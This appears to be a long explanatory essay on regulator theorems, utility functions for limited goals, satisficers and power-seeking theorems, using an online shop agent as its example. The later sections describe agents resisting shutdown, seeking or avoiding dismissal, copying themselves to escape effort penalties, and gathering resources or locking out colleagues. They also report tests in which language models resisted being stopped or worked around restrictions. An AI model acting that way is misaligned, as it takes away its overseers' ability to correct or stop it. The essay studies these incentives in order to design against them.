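Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes picks a response leading to outcome A and sometimes one leading to outcome B. Shifting probability toward whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy, which means the regulator wasn't the best possible. So in any one state, every response the best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. Switching between those responses achieves nothing, so a simpler regulator can use just one of them in each state. The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators responds as a function of the system's state.

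This function is all that "model" has to mean here. A printed list that pairs each fault code with a repair qualifies, even though nothing in it represents how payments work. John Wentworth observes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator that copied the system's state as its output would also count as a model. He adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows that state perfectly, whereas a real one has to infer it from sensors. The word "every" is also too strong, since Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators aren't models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that the mathematician John Baez questioned in a 2016 blog post whether Conant and Ashby's paper proves its title.

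Wentworth proposes conditions under which a regulator really would have to store a model. Information arrives in two stages, and the regulator must choose what to keep from the first before it sees the second, which determines the decision it faces. The possible decisions are varied enough that any difference in what the first stage implies about the system would matter to at least one of them. The regulator must also decide optimally while storing as little as possible.

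Under these conditions, what it stores must be equivalent to the probability of each possible state of the system, given the first batch of information. If it stored less, it would do worse on some decision, and it doesn't need to store more. An agent that reads a night's logs and leaves a short note for the morning is in a similar position, because it can't tell which question will come up. But a real agent is unlikely to decide optimally or write the shortest possible note, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

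### Canceling a known pattern

Control engineers have a similar slogan with a firmer proof, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham developed in the 1970s. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states informally that a good controller contains a model of the process that generates the signals it is meant to track. The same principle applies to disturbances the controller is meant to cancel.

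His familiar example is the integrator, a standard part of industrial controllers. Suppose a draught takes a steady 100 watts from the water bath, and the heater supplies 50 watts for each degree the water is below target. The bath settles two degrees below target, where the heater replaces the 100 watts being lost. Raising the response to 500 watts per degree shrinks the error to 0.2 degrees but doesn't remove it, and a very strong response can cause the overshooting that Wiener described.

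An integrator adds up the error over time and sets the heater by the total. While the water is too cold, the total keeps growing, and once the water reaches its target, the total holds the heater at 100 watts. With no error, an integrator's output is constant, so it can model only a constant draught. If the draught keeps getting stronger, the bath stays slightly too cold, because the heater's output can keep rising only if some error remains. To cancel a draught that rises and falls each day, the controller needs a part that can itself oscillate with a 24-hour period.

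Wonham's general argument assumes that the system always settles into perfect regulation and that outside signals affect the controller only when there is an error. Once the error is zero, the controller runs on its own, but it must still match a signal that may keep changing. Wonham proves that if the outside process is also observable from the controller's states, the controller must contain a faithful copy of that process's dynamics.

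Ashby's point about error control still holds, because the bath cools when the draught begins and the error disappears only after the controller has settled. The internal model principle also has limits. Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that the classical version covers linear systems that don't change over time, and that nonlinear versions need extra conditions. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) restate an abstract version in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* and find one of its assumptions "rather difficult to motivate."

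For the shop, the principle suggests that an agent should learn the pattern of the evening rush instead of adding servers only after the checkout slows. This is sensible advice, but the theorem supports it only by analogy, because the theorem is about removing error completely and the shop just needs pages to load within a second.

### Having a model without being one

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that applies to every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. They start with a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. An agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

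Their example of a good set is room temperatures from 19 to 25°C. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating on when it reads 20 or below and off when it reads 24 or above. The largest regulating set then contains the states with the heating on at 19 to 24 degrees and the states with it off at 20 to 25. A room at 25 degrees with the heating on is in the good set but not in the regulating set, because it will be at 26 on the next step.

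An observer can interpret the thermostat as having beliefs. "On" stands for the belief that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees, and "off" for the belief that it is between 20 and 25. Virgo and colleagues require these beliefs to change as a careful reasoner's would, though the reasoner may forget details. If the heating is on and the sensor reads 24, the reasoner knows that the room is at 24 degrees. The thermostat then switches to "off." This meets the requirement because a reasoner who forgot the exact temperature could still believe that it is between 20 and 25.

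The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied. The model depends partly on the observer, who chooses the goal and the regulating set. It can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, and the interpretation doesn't explain how it works. The model would reflect real knowledge in the case of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should begin by building a model, because their own theorem also covers regulators with trivial models, such as the doorstop.

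For someone delegating maintenance, the regulating set is probably more useful than the model. A checkout whose disk will be full in an hour is in the good set but not in the regulating set, and an ordinary availability check won't detect this. The guarantee holds only for the environment in the definition, so if someone opens a window, the thermostat may no longer have a regulating set.

Ruffini's own result uses compression instead of beliefs. He treats the regulator and its world as computer programs and measures the complexity of the world's output by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. A regulator is good if the output is simpler with it than without it, and Δ is the difference in bits. The two programs share *M* bits if knowing one shortens the description of the other by *M* bits. Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more probable before the output is seen.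 Given the output, the probability of any particular pair of programs is then at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), so this upper limit halves each time Δ − *M* grows by one bit.

This theorem doesn't require linearity or perfect regulation, but it shows only that regulators without a model are improbable. For example, a short program that switches off a complicated machine makes the machine's output very simple while carrying little information about the machine. Engineers also usually know how a regulator came about, so they have little reason to adopt Ruffini's starting probabilities. No algorithm can compute the shortest program in general, so in practice Δ has to be estimated with ordinary compression.

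### When the agent can't keep up

An online shop is an open environment where new kinds of fault keep appearing, so nobody can list them all or calculate how many responses the agent needs. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) applies requisite variety to AI systems in general but omits the condition on repeated outcomes. Without that condition, the formula overstates how many responses an agent needs whenever one response cures several faults. A cooling plant, with its fixed set of valves and pumps, fits Ashby's table better than incident response, where an agent can write a new command for each fault. For the shop, the law can at best indicate which changes would help.

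Suppose the agent can only restart servers, and it keeps meeting faults that a restart doesn't fix. The remedy that follows most directly from the law is to grant it more permissions, since each one adds responses. If none of the agent's responses fixes a fault, a smarter model with the same permissions can't fix it either. But the law doesn't guarantee that a new permission will help, and it doesn't account for the harm one can do, such as allowing the agent to delete the orders database.

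Part of the case for a more capable model follows from a theorem. The H(R|D) term means that an agent wastes its responses if it doesn't match them consistently to faults. A better model may match them better, but only if it can tell the faults apart. Ashby showed that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel, so an agent that sees only "up" or "down" may need better monitoring more than a better model. The stronger claim, that the agent must understand the system it looks after, is an analogy drawn from the good-regulator slogan.

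Under the same law, the owner can reduce the disturbances instead of adding responses, for example by banning new releases before a busy weekend or keeping spare servers so that a single failure has no effect. Investigation may also show that the 12 faults have only three underlying causes. Ashby called such a regularity a constraint and thought that finding one was often the only hope for a regulator whose capacity couldn't grow. He also mentioned lowering the standard, which for the shop would mean tolerating more downtime.

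Passing unfamiliar cases to people fits the law if the people count as part of the regulator, because their responses add to the agent's. But the counting law leaves out time. Ashby's mouse has to reach its hole before the cat's claws strike, and an engineer woken at 3 a.m. may take half an hour to start work. The agent also has to recognize that a case is unfamiliar, which takes information it may not have. None of these theorems determines which cases the agent should pass on, so the owner has to decide by judgment and testing.

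## How can the three kinds of goal be written as utility functions?

A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that better serve the agent's goal. It can therefore rank two outcomes that both satisfy a temporal-logic formula, which the formula alone can't do. An agent that uses a utility function picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

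### The formulas

Suppose the online shop sells mugs, and its agent counts them at the end of each week for T weeks. Let xₜ be the number of mugs at count t. Let pₜ be 1 if the owner's condition, such as "at least 90 mugs," holds at that count, and 0 otherwise. The deadline is count d, the target level is m, and rₜ is the reward for week t, such as that week's revenue.

| Goal | Utility | In words |
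|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1 if pₜ = 1 for some t ≤ d, otherwise 0 | Full marks if the condition holds at least once by the deadline |
| Maintenance, strict | 1 if pₜ = 1 for every t ≤ T, otherwise 0 | Full marks only if the condition never fails |
| Maintenance, share of time | (p₁ + … + p_T) / T | The fraction of counts at which the condition holds |
| Maintenance, target | −[(x₁ − m)² + … + (x_T − m)²] / T | A penalty that grows with the squared distance from the target, in either direction |
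| Maximization | r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | The total reward, with no upper limit |

The first three functions can't exceed 1 and the fourth can't exceed zero. Only the last has no ceiling.

### Four plans for one shop

The shop starts with 60 mugs and normally sells 20 a week at $10 each. The owner wants about 100 in stock but counts 90 as enough, and wants the agent to reach that level by the second count. The agent has four possible plans for the next four weeks.

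| Plan | What the agent does | Stock at each count | Mugs sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | Orders nothing | 40, 20, 0, 0 | 60 |
| Order once | Orders 60 mugs in week 1, then stops | 100, 80, 60, 40 | 80 |
| Recheck | Does the same, then tops the stock up to 100 every week; the week 3 delivery comes a week late | 100, 100, 80, 100 | 80 |
| Expand | Buys more every week and advertises | 200, 300, 400, 500 | 280 |

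The utility functions score these plans as follows.

| Utility | Do little | Order once | Recheck | Expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maintenance, strict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maintenance, share of time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Maintenance, target | −7,500 | −1,400 | −100 | −75,000 |
| Maximization (revenue) | $600 | $800 | $800 | $2,800 |

The achievement function gives the last three plans the same score, because it ignores everything after the first success. The strict maintenance function scores rechecking the same as doing nothing, because of one late delivery. Only expansion, the plan that piles up mugs, gets full marks, since a shop with 300 spare mugs can get through any delay without running short. Measuring the share of time that the shop has enough mugs gives rechecking more credit but still ranks expansion first. Both maintenance functions have a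 floor of 90 mugs and no ceiling, so extra mugs never lower the score.

Only the target function ranks rechecking first, and it ranks expansion below doing nothing. Squaring also penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. One week that is 20 mugs short adds 400 to the penalty before averaging, while two weeks that are each 10 short together add 200.

Scores are comparable only within a row. As Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the preferences it expresses. The −75,000 means only that expansion ranks last in that row.

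The ties in the achievement row also depend on the first delivery being certain. If each supplier has a 95% chance of delivering on time, one order has an expected utility of 0.95. Placing the same order with two independent suppliers raises that to 0.9975, and this function subtracts nothing for the 60 surplus mugs, so the agent should order twice.

### Horizons and discounting

Revenue leaves out the cost of the mugs. If each mug costs the shop $4, expansion brings in $2,800 but spends $2,880 on stock, before any advertising. Doing little makes the most cash over the four weeks, $600. Ordering once makes $560 and rechecking makes $320. Doing little comes out ahead because the sum stops at week 4 and gives no value to unsold mugs. The rechecking agent still has 100 of them at that point, while the agent that does little has none.

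The last week counted is the *horizon*, and moving it changes the ranking. Rechecking first moves ahead in week 10. By then, an owner who rechecks has made $1,040, while one who ordered once has made $960 and sold the last mug. An owner who has to use a short horizon can instead put a value on what is left at the end. If leftover mugs are valued at cost, both plans are worth $720 after four weeks.

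For work with no end date, the usual device is *discounting*, which gives later rewards less weight:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If no single reward exceeds R, the total can't exceed R/(1 − γ), so even an endless plan gets a finite score. With γ = 0.9 per week, just over half the weight falls in the first seven weeks, and rechecking scores about $1,046 while ordering once scores about $697. If the shop stays the same but γ drops to 0.8, later weeks count for less. Rechecking then scores about $450 and ordering once about $498, so the agent should order once and stop.

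Discounting suits maintenance goals badly. With γ = 0.9, an outage in week 20 counts about 14% as much as the same outage in week 1, though customers in both weeks are equally unable to pay. The alternative, the long-run average, weights all weeks equally. But no finite stretch affects it, so a checkout that is down for its first year and works forever after gets a perfect score. Abel and Ho add that average rewards are harder to compute with than discounted ones.

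An achievement goal needs a deadline, or an agent may put it off forever. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can either collect a reward and finish or wait a step. Its utility is 1 if it ever collects the reward and 0 if it never does. Acting tomorrow is then always as good as acting today, so a planner that reasons one step at a time can end up waiting forever.

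### Diminishing returns and target ranges

A utility function is *concave* if each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. When each unit adds strictly less, economists call this diminishing returns. The logarithm is a common choice. With it, going from $500 to $1,000 adds as much utility as going from $1,000 to $2,000.

Taking the logarithm of revenue would keep the four plans in the same order, because more revenue still scores higher, but it would change how an agent treats gambles. An even chance of $2,800 or $100 averages $1,450, so an agent that maximizes expected revenue prefers it to a certain $800. An agent with logarithmic utility takes the $800, because the natural logarithm of 800 is 6.68, while the logarithms of the gamble's two outcomes average 6.27.

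Concavity also changes how an agent divides its effort between goals. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026), a set of tests for language models, gives the model two totals to increase, starting at 110 and 120, and lets it add at most ten units at each step. The reward is the sum of the increases in the totals' base-1.01 logarithms. Adding all ten units to the smaller total earns 8.7 points, while adding them to the larger earns 8.0. When both totals are 120, splitting the ten units evenly earns 8.2 and adding them all to one total earns 8.0. A further penalty for imbalance strengthens the incentive to keep the totals balanced.

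Two of their other tests use homeostatic goals. The model loses no points while a variable is within 10 units of its target. Outside that band, it loses 10 points for every unit of distance from the target. If the target were 100 mugs, the model would lose no points for having 110 in stock, but it would lose 110 points for having 111.

Pihlakas has proposed that AI systems' goals combine target ranges for quantities that do harm in excess, such as food or body temperature, with diminishing returns for quantities that people can nearly always use more of, such as money. As one goal nears its target, further work on it adds little utility, so the agent should turn to whichever goal is in the worst state.

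The result depends on how the designer weighs the goals against each other. Suppose the shop agent's utility is the natural logarithm of revenue minus *w* times the stock penalty. Compared with rechecking, expansion gains 1.25 from revenue and loses 74,900*w* from overstocking, so the agent prefers rechecking if *w* is above about 1/60,000. If the agent counted stock in crates of 100 mugs instead, the penalty would shrink by a factor of 10,000, and *w* would have to be above about 1/6. If the designer changes the units but not the weight, the agent can end up choosing expansion and filling the warehouse with mugs. Pihlakas also acknowledges that a badly set target can do damage, because an agent trying to reach an impossible level may harm goals whose targets are sensible.

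### What a reward signal can't express

Many AI agents get their goals through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers often assume the *reward hypothesis*, that maximizing expected total reward can capture anything people mean by a goal. In the standard form, the reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

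*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by a Markov reward. Its simplest example is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction but must always move in the same one. In the shop, the rule might be to send every parcel in an order with the same courier. If "always courier A" and "always courier B" both earn the highest possible total, then either courier is a best choice for each parcel, so splitting the order between them also earns the highest total. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) generalizes the argument. A Markov reward can only fix which actions are best in each state, so it can't require choices in different states to match. It also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best strategy.

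Abel and colleagues tested how common these cases are by drawing random sets of acceptable behaviors in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires a description of the environment. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

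The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. If the state includes the courier used for the first parcel, a simple reward can penalize switching. A *reward machine* generalizes this by adding a small set of internal states that track the relevant history. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as storing just enough of the past to make the reward Markov again. Strict maintenance requires remembering only whether the condition has ever failed. The share-of-time and target functions require no memory because they add up a score for each count.

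Other researchers change how rewards determine the agent's objective. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) replaces the discounted sum with other ways of combining rewards that the agent can compute by updating a running summary of fixed size, which includes the maximum and minimum but not the median. The maximum of the values pₜ gives the achievement function, and the minimum gives strict maintenance. Ávila Pires and colleagues add a running total to the state and penalize its final distance from zero. If the total starts at −3 and each apple adds one point, the agent does best by collecting exactly three apples. Changing the starting number changes the target without retraining, and they trained a single agent that could finish the video game Pong with any of a range of requested scores.

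Memory doesn't solve every problem with discounting. Suppose one supplier delivers in week 1 with 95% probability and otherwise never, while another always delivers, but in week 10. If the goal is to get the mugs eventually, the second is better. But with a reward of 1 on delivery and γ = 0.9, the first scores 0.95 and the second 0.39. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects this case, but a reliable supplier that takes 100 weeks would still lose. Alur, Bansal and colleagues use this kind of contrast in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to prove that no single discounted reward, even one with memory, preserves "eventually" for every possible set of probabilities in the environment. The same holds for "always."

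Average rewards can express both "eventually" and "always" goals. For "eventually," the agent earns 1 at every step after it first succeeds, and for "always," it earns 1 at every step until it first fails. The expected long-run average then equals the probability of satisfying the goal. A harder goal is that a condition hold infinitely often, which for a checkout service means that every outage must end. Alur and colleagues found that no reward machine designed without reference to the environment's states and actions preserves this goal, even with average rewards. They left open whether a machine tailored to the environment could. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), Le and colleagues settled the question in 2024 with a translation into average rewards that covers a broad class of such goals.

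A learning agent may also have too little evidence to choose well. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, consider two actions that look identical until a rare event, when one leads permanently to success and the other permanently to failure. If the event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on each trial, an agent that makes 1,000 trials has less than a 10% chance of seeing it even once. Because the event could be rarer still, no fixed number of trials guarantees a good choice. Yang and colleagues prove that such guarantees are possible only for temporal-logic goals whose outcome is settled within a known number of steps. With a deadline, an event too rare to learn about is also unlikely to occur in time, so it has little effect on the expected result. A guarantee is therefore possible for "keep the checkout up for 30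 days" but not for "keep the checkout up" with no end date.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives exact conditions for a Markov reward to represent someone's preferences. As Abel and Ho summarize them, the preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about how preferences carry over time. One of the four, continuity, excludes an owner who wouldn't accept the smallest added risk of leaking customers' data for any amount of revenue, so that owner needs a separate constraint as well as a reward.

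*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the broader claim that a single reward maximized in expectation can't represent biological drives, because an animal needs to keep its body within survivable limits rather than maximize any one quantity. This seems too strong. A utility of 1 for staying within every limit and 0 otherwise is a single number, and a reward that depends on past states can supply it over a fixed period. But maximizing that reward in expectation can't represent an animal that is content with a 95% chance of survival when it could have 99%.

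### Bounded, reachable and limited

People often call a goal "limited" when they mean one of three things. The utility may be bounded, so that every outcome scores between two fixed values. The target may be reachable, so that the agent can attain an outcome at least as good as any other. Or the effort may be limited, so that the agent stops working at some point. A utility function can have one of these properties without the others.

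| Goal | Bounded utility? | Reachable target? | Limited effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if stock reaches 90 by the deadline, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| R/(R + 1,000), where R is revenue in dollars | Yes | No | No |
| −(stock − 100)² | Only from above | Yes | No |
| Revenue, with at most $50 and one hour to spend | No | No | Yes |

The second goal is a maximization goal with a bounded utility. It scores 0.5 at $1,000 and 0.9 at $9,000, and never reaches 1. The third goal's score has no lower limit, because enough extra mugs can push it below any number, but an agent with exactly 100 mugs already has the highest possible score.

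Even a reachable target doesn't limit effort if the agent can't be certain it has reached it. Suppose the agent is 99% sure there are at least 90 mugs in the stockroom and can fix any shortfall before the deadline. A recount raises its chance of success to 99.9%, a second raises it to 99.99%, and each increases expected utility a little. A designer can subtract a penalty for effort. If the penalty is 0.001 per recount, the first recount is worth making because it adds 0.009 to expected utility before the penalty, but the second isn't because it adds only 0.0009.

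A reader of Pihlakas's proposal objected that an agent could get around such a penalty. The reader imagined an AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, with a small penalty for every action it takes. It won't build a fortress around the bin, but it could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the penalty. The copy would then keep working to make the count a little more certain, with almost no effort from the original.

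Pihlakas replied that the cost isn't close to zero, because the original agent remains responsible for whatever its copy does. Pihlakas also argued that an agent should have many goals, some of which the fortress would damage, and that it should apply diminishing returns to wall-building too. And a request for 100 paperclips rarely means that the number must stay at 100, since someone will probably come to collect them. This last point is a good reason to write the task as an achievement goal. The others work only if the designer, besides setting a target for the paperclip count, has given the agent those additional goals and made it count the copy's actions as its own.

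## Does a limited goal keep an agent's actions limited?

A request for 100 paperclips limits the number of paperclips, but not what an agent may do to make sure they get made. An *instrumental incentive* is a reason to seek something, such as resources or continued operation, because it helps with the given goal. Maximization goals create these incentives because an agent told to maximize revenue, for example, can nearly always use more money and servers. An agent with a limited goal may already have all it needs, so its incentives come from doubt about whether the job is done or will stay done.

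### Making sure of a modest result

The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to one of its chapters, summarizes the case of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Even when the job seems done, the agent might have miscounted or have a false memory. Another check always makes it a little surer of the total, so it gains more by checking than by stopping. Bostrom feared that such an agent would turn most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense.

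The same reasoning applies to tasks other than counting. A shop's agent whose only goal is a correct March report could make success slightly more likely by storing copies on extra servers, keeping its database access in case a figure needs correcting, or locking out a colleague who might edit the ledger.

How far the agent goes depends on what these steps require and whether they can backfire. If it is already 99.99% sure of success, all further precautions together can add at most 0.0001 to its chances. Taking over a data center to recheck the figures would lower its chances overall if doing so carried even a 1 in 1,000 risk of getting the agent shut down before it delivered the report.

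A deadline also helps, because the agent's incentive to keep acting ends when the deadline passes. If the report is due on Friday, nothing the agent does on Saturday can change whether a correct report existed on Friday. A goal of sending the report "as soon as possible" lacks this effect. If the agent discovers on Saturday that it sent the wrong file, it can still improve its result by sending the right one quickly, so it has a reason to keep checking indefinitely.

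### Why "good enough" may not be enough

A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that building one is a less safe remedy than it seems. In his example, the agent's utility is proportional to the number of paperclips, and its target is an expected total of nine. Being 90% sure that it has made ten meets this target, so it neither makes more nor counts them again.

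Suppose, though, that this agent can rewrite its own code. A maximizer with the same utility function always picks the plan with the highest expected utility, so it should do at least as well as the satisficer. If the satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its threshold, turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the planning to that maximizer would reach the threshold too, perhaps with less work, and the satisficer's decision rule allows this.

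The word "want" in Armstrong's title is stronger than this argument supports. A satisficer is indifferent between plans that meet its threshold, so what it does depends on how it breaks ties. One commenter did find a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself to reach its target. Sally, a satisficer, enters a game show with a target of nine expected paperclips. Depending on a coin toss, she either gets eight paperclips or is offered nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total at the start is 8.5, below her target. If she became a maximizer, she would refuse the nine and take the ten, which would raise her expected total to 9. She could get the same result without rewriting herself if she could commit in advance to refusing the nine.

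Other commenters objected that the conclusion depends on the definition of a satisficer. If the shop's agent needs an *expected* revenue of $60,000, a 1% chance of $6 million is good enough. An agent whose utility rises with revenue up to $60,000 and then stays flat would value that gamble at $600, so it would much prefer a reliable $59,000. But this second agent maximizes a capped utility function, so it has the incentive Bostrom described to make sure it gets the $60,000.

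In reply to Armstrong's essay, one reader pointed out that an agent required to *stay* above its threshold could blind itself or switch itself off once it got there, since no new information could then lower its estimate. A commenter in the forum discussion *A Little Puzzle about Termination* similarly doubts that "achieve G with probability p" is a stable goal for an AI that can change itself.

Current agents routinely write and start other programs, so the risk that an agent will build a maximizer is a more practical worry than the risk that it will become one. Suppose the shop's agent has to bring in $60,000 this month and launches an advertising program told to maximize sales. When revenue reaches $60,000, the agent stops, but the program may keep buying advertisements. The owner therefore needs any limits on the agent to apply to the programs it starts, and those programs to stop when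 the agent does.

### How duration changes the incentive

The value of a precaution depends heavily on how long the goal lasts. Suppose the shop's checkout must never fail, and it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day, independent of other days. The chance of getting through *n* days without a failure is then 0.9999ⁿ.

| Duration | Chance of success | Chance with half the daily risk | Gain from halving the risk | Gain from removing it |
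|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.9999 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| 30 days | 0.997 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | 0.003 |
| 1 year | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 10 years | 0.694 | 0.833 | 0.139 | 0.306 |
| 100 years | 0.026 | 0.161 | 0.135 | 0.974 |

Halving the risk is worth about 2,800 times as much for a ten-year goal as for a one-day goal. If the precaution reduces the agent's utility by 0.001, it is worthwhile only for goals longer than about 20 days. The gain from halving the risk is greatest for goals of about 38 years, because longer goals will probably fail with or without the precaution. The gain from removing the risk entirely keeps growing with the length of the goal.

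The last column also shows the most that any precaution, however drastic, can add to the agent's chance of success. An agent with a one-day goal should reject any measure that has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of backfiring. An agent with a ten-year goal could accept a 30% chance of disaster if the measure removed all other risk, because the agent's chance of success would rise from 0.69 to 0.70.

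These figures assume strict maintenance, in which one failure counts as total failure. If the agent's score is instead the share of days on which the checkout works, and every failure lasts one day, halving the risk adds 0.00005 to its expected score whether the goal lasts a day or a decade. If failures are permanent, duration matters again, and halving the risk raises the expected share of working days over ten years from about 0.84 to 0.91. The agent therefore has much less reason for extreme caution when it can recover from a failure.

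A short goal offers less protection when something immediately threatens the goal. If the owner is about to cancel a half-finished report, blocking the cancellation could raise the chance of finishing it from zero to nearly one. In tests, language models have sometimes resisted being stopped, even when their tasks were bounded. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had at times worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

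### What wording removes the incentive to avoid shutdown?

An agent whose goal is to keep the checkout available has a reason to avoid being switched off, because the next outage may then go unrepaired and the goal would not be met. This reason is weaker if a competent replacement takes over, provided that the goal only requires the checkout to stay available. If the goal is "Make sure that *you* keep the checkout available", the agent would fail even if its replacement worked perfectly.

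A natural fix is to write "keep the checkout available while you are assigned to it." In temporal logic this is □(assigned → available), meaning that the checkout is available at every moment when the agent is assigned to it. Once the owner ends the assignment, the checkout's condition no longer affects whether the goal is met, so shutdown isn't a failure.

However, this wording can create the opposite incentive. At the daily risk in the table, a strict agent that serves for ten years succeeds with probability 0.69, while one that the owner dismisses at once is certain to succeed. Getting itself dismissed at once would therefore raise the agent's probability of success by 0.31. Other ways of scoring the work also give the agent a reason to seek or avoid dismissal. An agent that earns a point for every working day on the assignment would miss out on later points if dismissed, while one that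 loses a point for every day of downtime would avoid further losses.

In principle, a designer could credit a dismissed agent with the score it would have expected from staying, so that dismissal neither helps nor hurts it. But the estimate has to be accurate, and an agent that doesn't care whether it is dismissed also has no reason to keep its off switch working.

| Instruction | Effect of shutdown on the goal | What the agent has a reason to do |
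|---|---|---|
| "Deliver the March report by Friday" | Failure if the report isn't ready; no effect after Friday | Check and protect the report until Friday |
| "Keep the checkout available" | Likely failure, unless something else maintains it | Protect the checkout and itself without end |
| "Keep the checkout available until May 1" | Likely failure before May 1; no effect afterwards | Protect both until May 1 |
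| "Keep the checkout available while you are assigned to it" | No failure | Protect the checkout, or possibly seek dismissal |
| "Maximize revenue" | Loss of all the revenue it would still have added | Gather resources and stay in operation without end |

The most practical wording probably combines the assignment clause with a separate rule that the agent must not try to extend or end its assignment, and must hand over and stop when the owner withdraws the assignment. The owner's account should record the assignment where the agent can't edit it. An agent that strictly maximized its score could still look for loopholes. Language-model agents may follow their instructions less literally, and for them the clause at least makes clear that the owner doesn't count removal as a failure.

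### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what share of all possible goals would give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. They modeled an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, each with a reward. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, meaning one that collects as much reward as possible.

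"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a state's *power* as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from that state. The calculation averages the best value the agent could obtain over many reward functions, leaves out the reward for the current state, and rescales the result. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards, because it can choose the better state.

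The theorems don't depend on this random choice of rewards. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and count the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. Suppose an agent can end up in shutdown or in one of two other states, and the rewards are 10, 5 and 0. Of the six ways to assign them, shutdown is best in two and staying on is best in four. With 99 other end states and no equal rewards, shutdown is best in 1% of assignments.

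The general result compares two actions, where the first leads to all the options of the second under different labels, and perhaps to more. If the agent can't reach those options in any other way, the first action is optimal under at least as many reward assignments as the second. It follows that, for agents that maximize long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most assignments, as long as shutdown is a single state with no exit and the agent has enough alternatives.

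The theorem covers limited goals, but an owner can't use it to work out which assignment of rewards a particular goal corresponds to. Suppose the reward is 1 in every state where the March report exists and 0 elsewhere. If the report still exists after the agent shuts down, the shutdown state also has a reward of 1, and no state has a higher one. Most ways of reassigning those rewards among the states could favor staying on, and this agent would still have no reason to do so.

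Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't fully observe most real environments and that trained agents are rarely optimal. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents that care about the distant future tend to gather resources at others' expense. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so some assignments of reward are more likely than others.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that an agent tends to seek power if it is *retargetable*, even if it isn't optimal. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if swapping the values of two outcomes can redirect its choice from one to the other. Turner had already extended the argument to satisficers in 2021, so having an agent settle for a good enough outcome doesn't by itself avoid the result.

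An agent isn't retargetable in this sense if it always takes the same action or can't reach the alternatives. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing its reward couldn't get it to collect a prize elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to make agents more retargetable, and therefore more likely to seek power, though they describe this as speculation. These exceptions also suggest a safeguard, since changing the goal can't turn off a shutdown mechanism that works the same way whatever goal the owner has typed.

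### From permuted rewards to real agents

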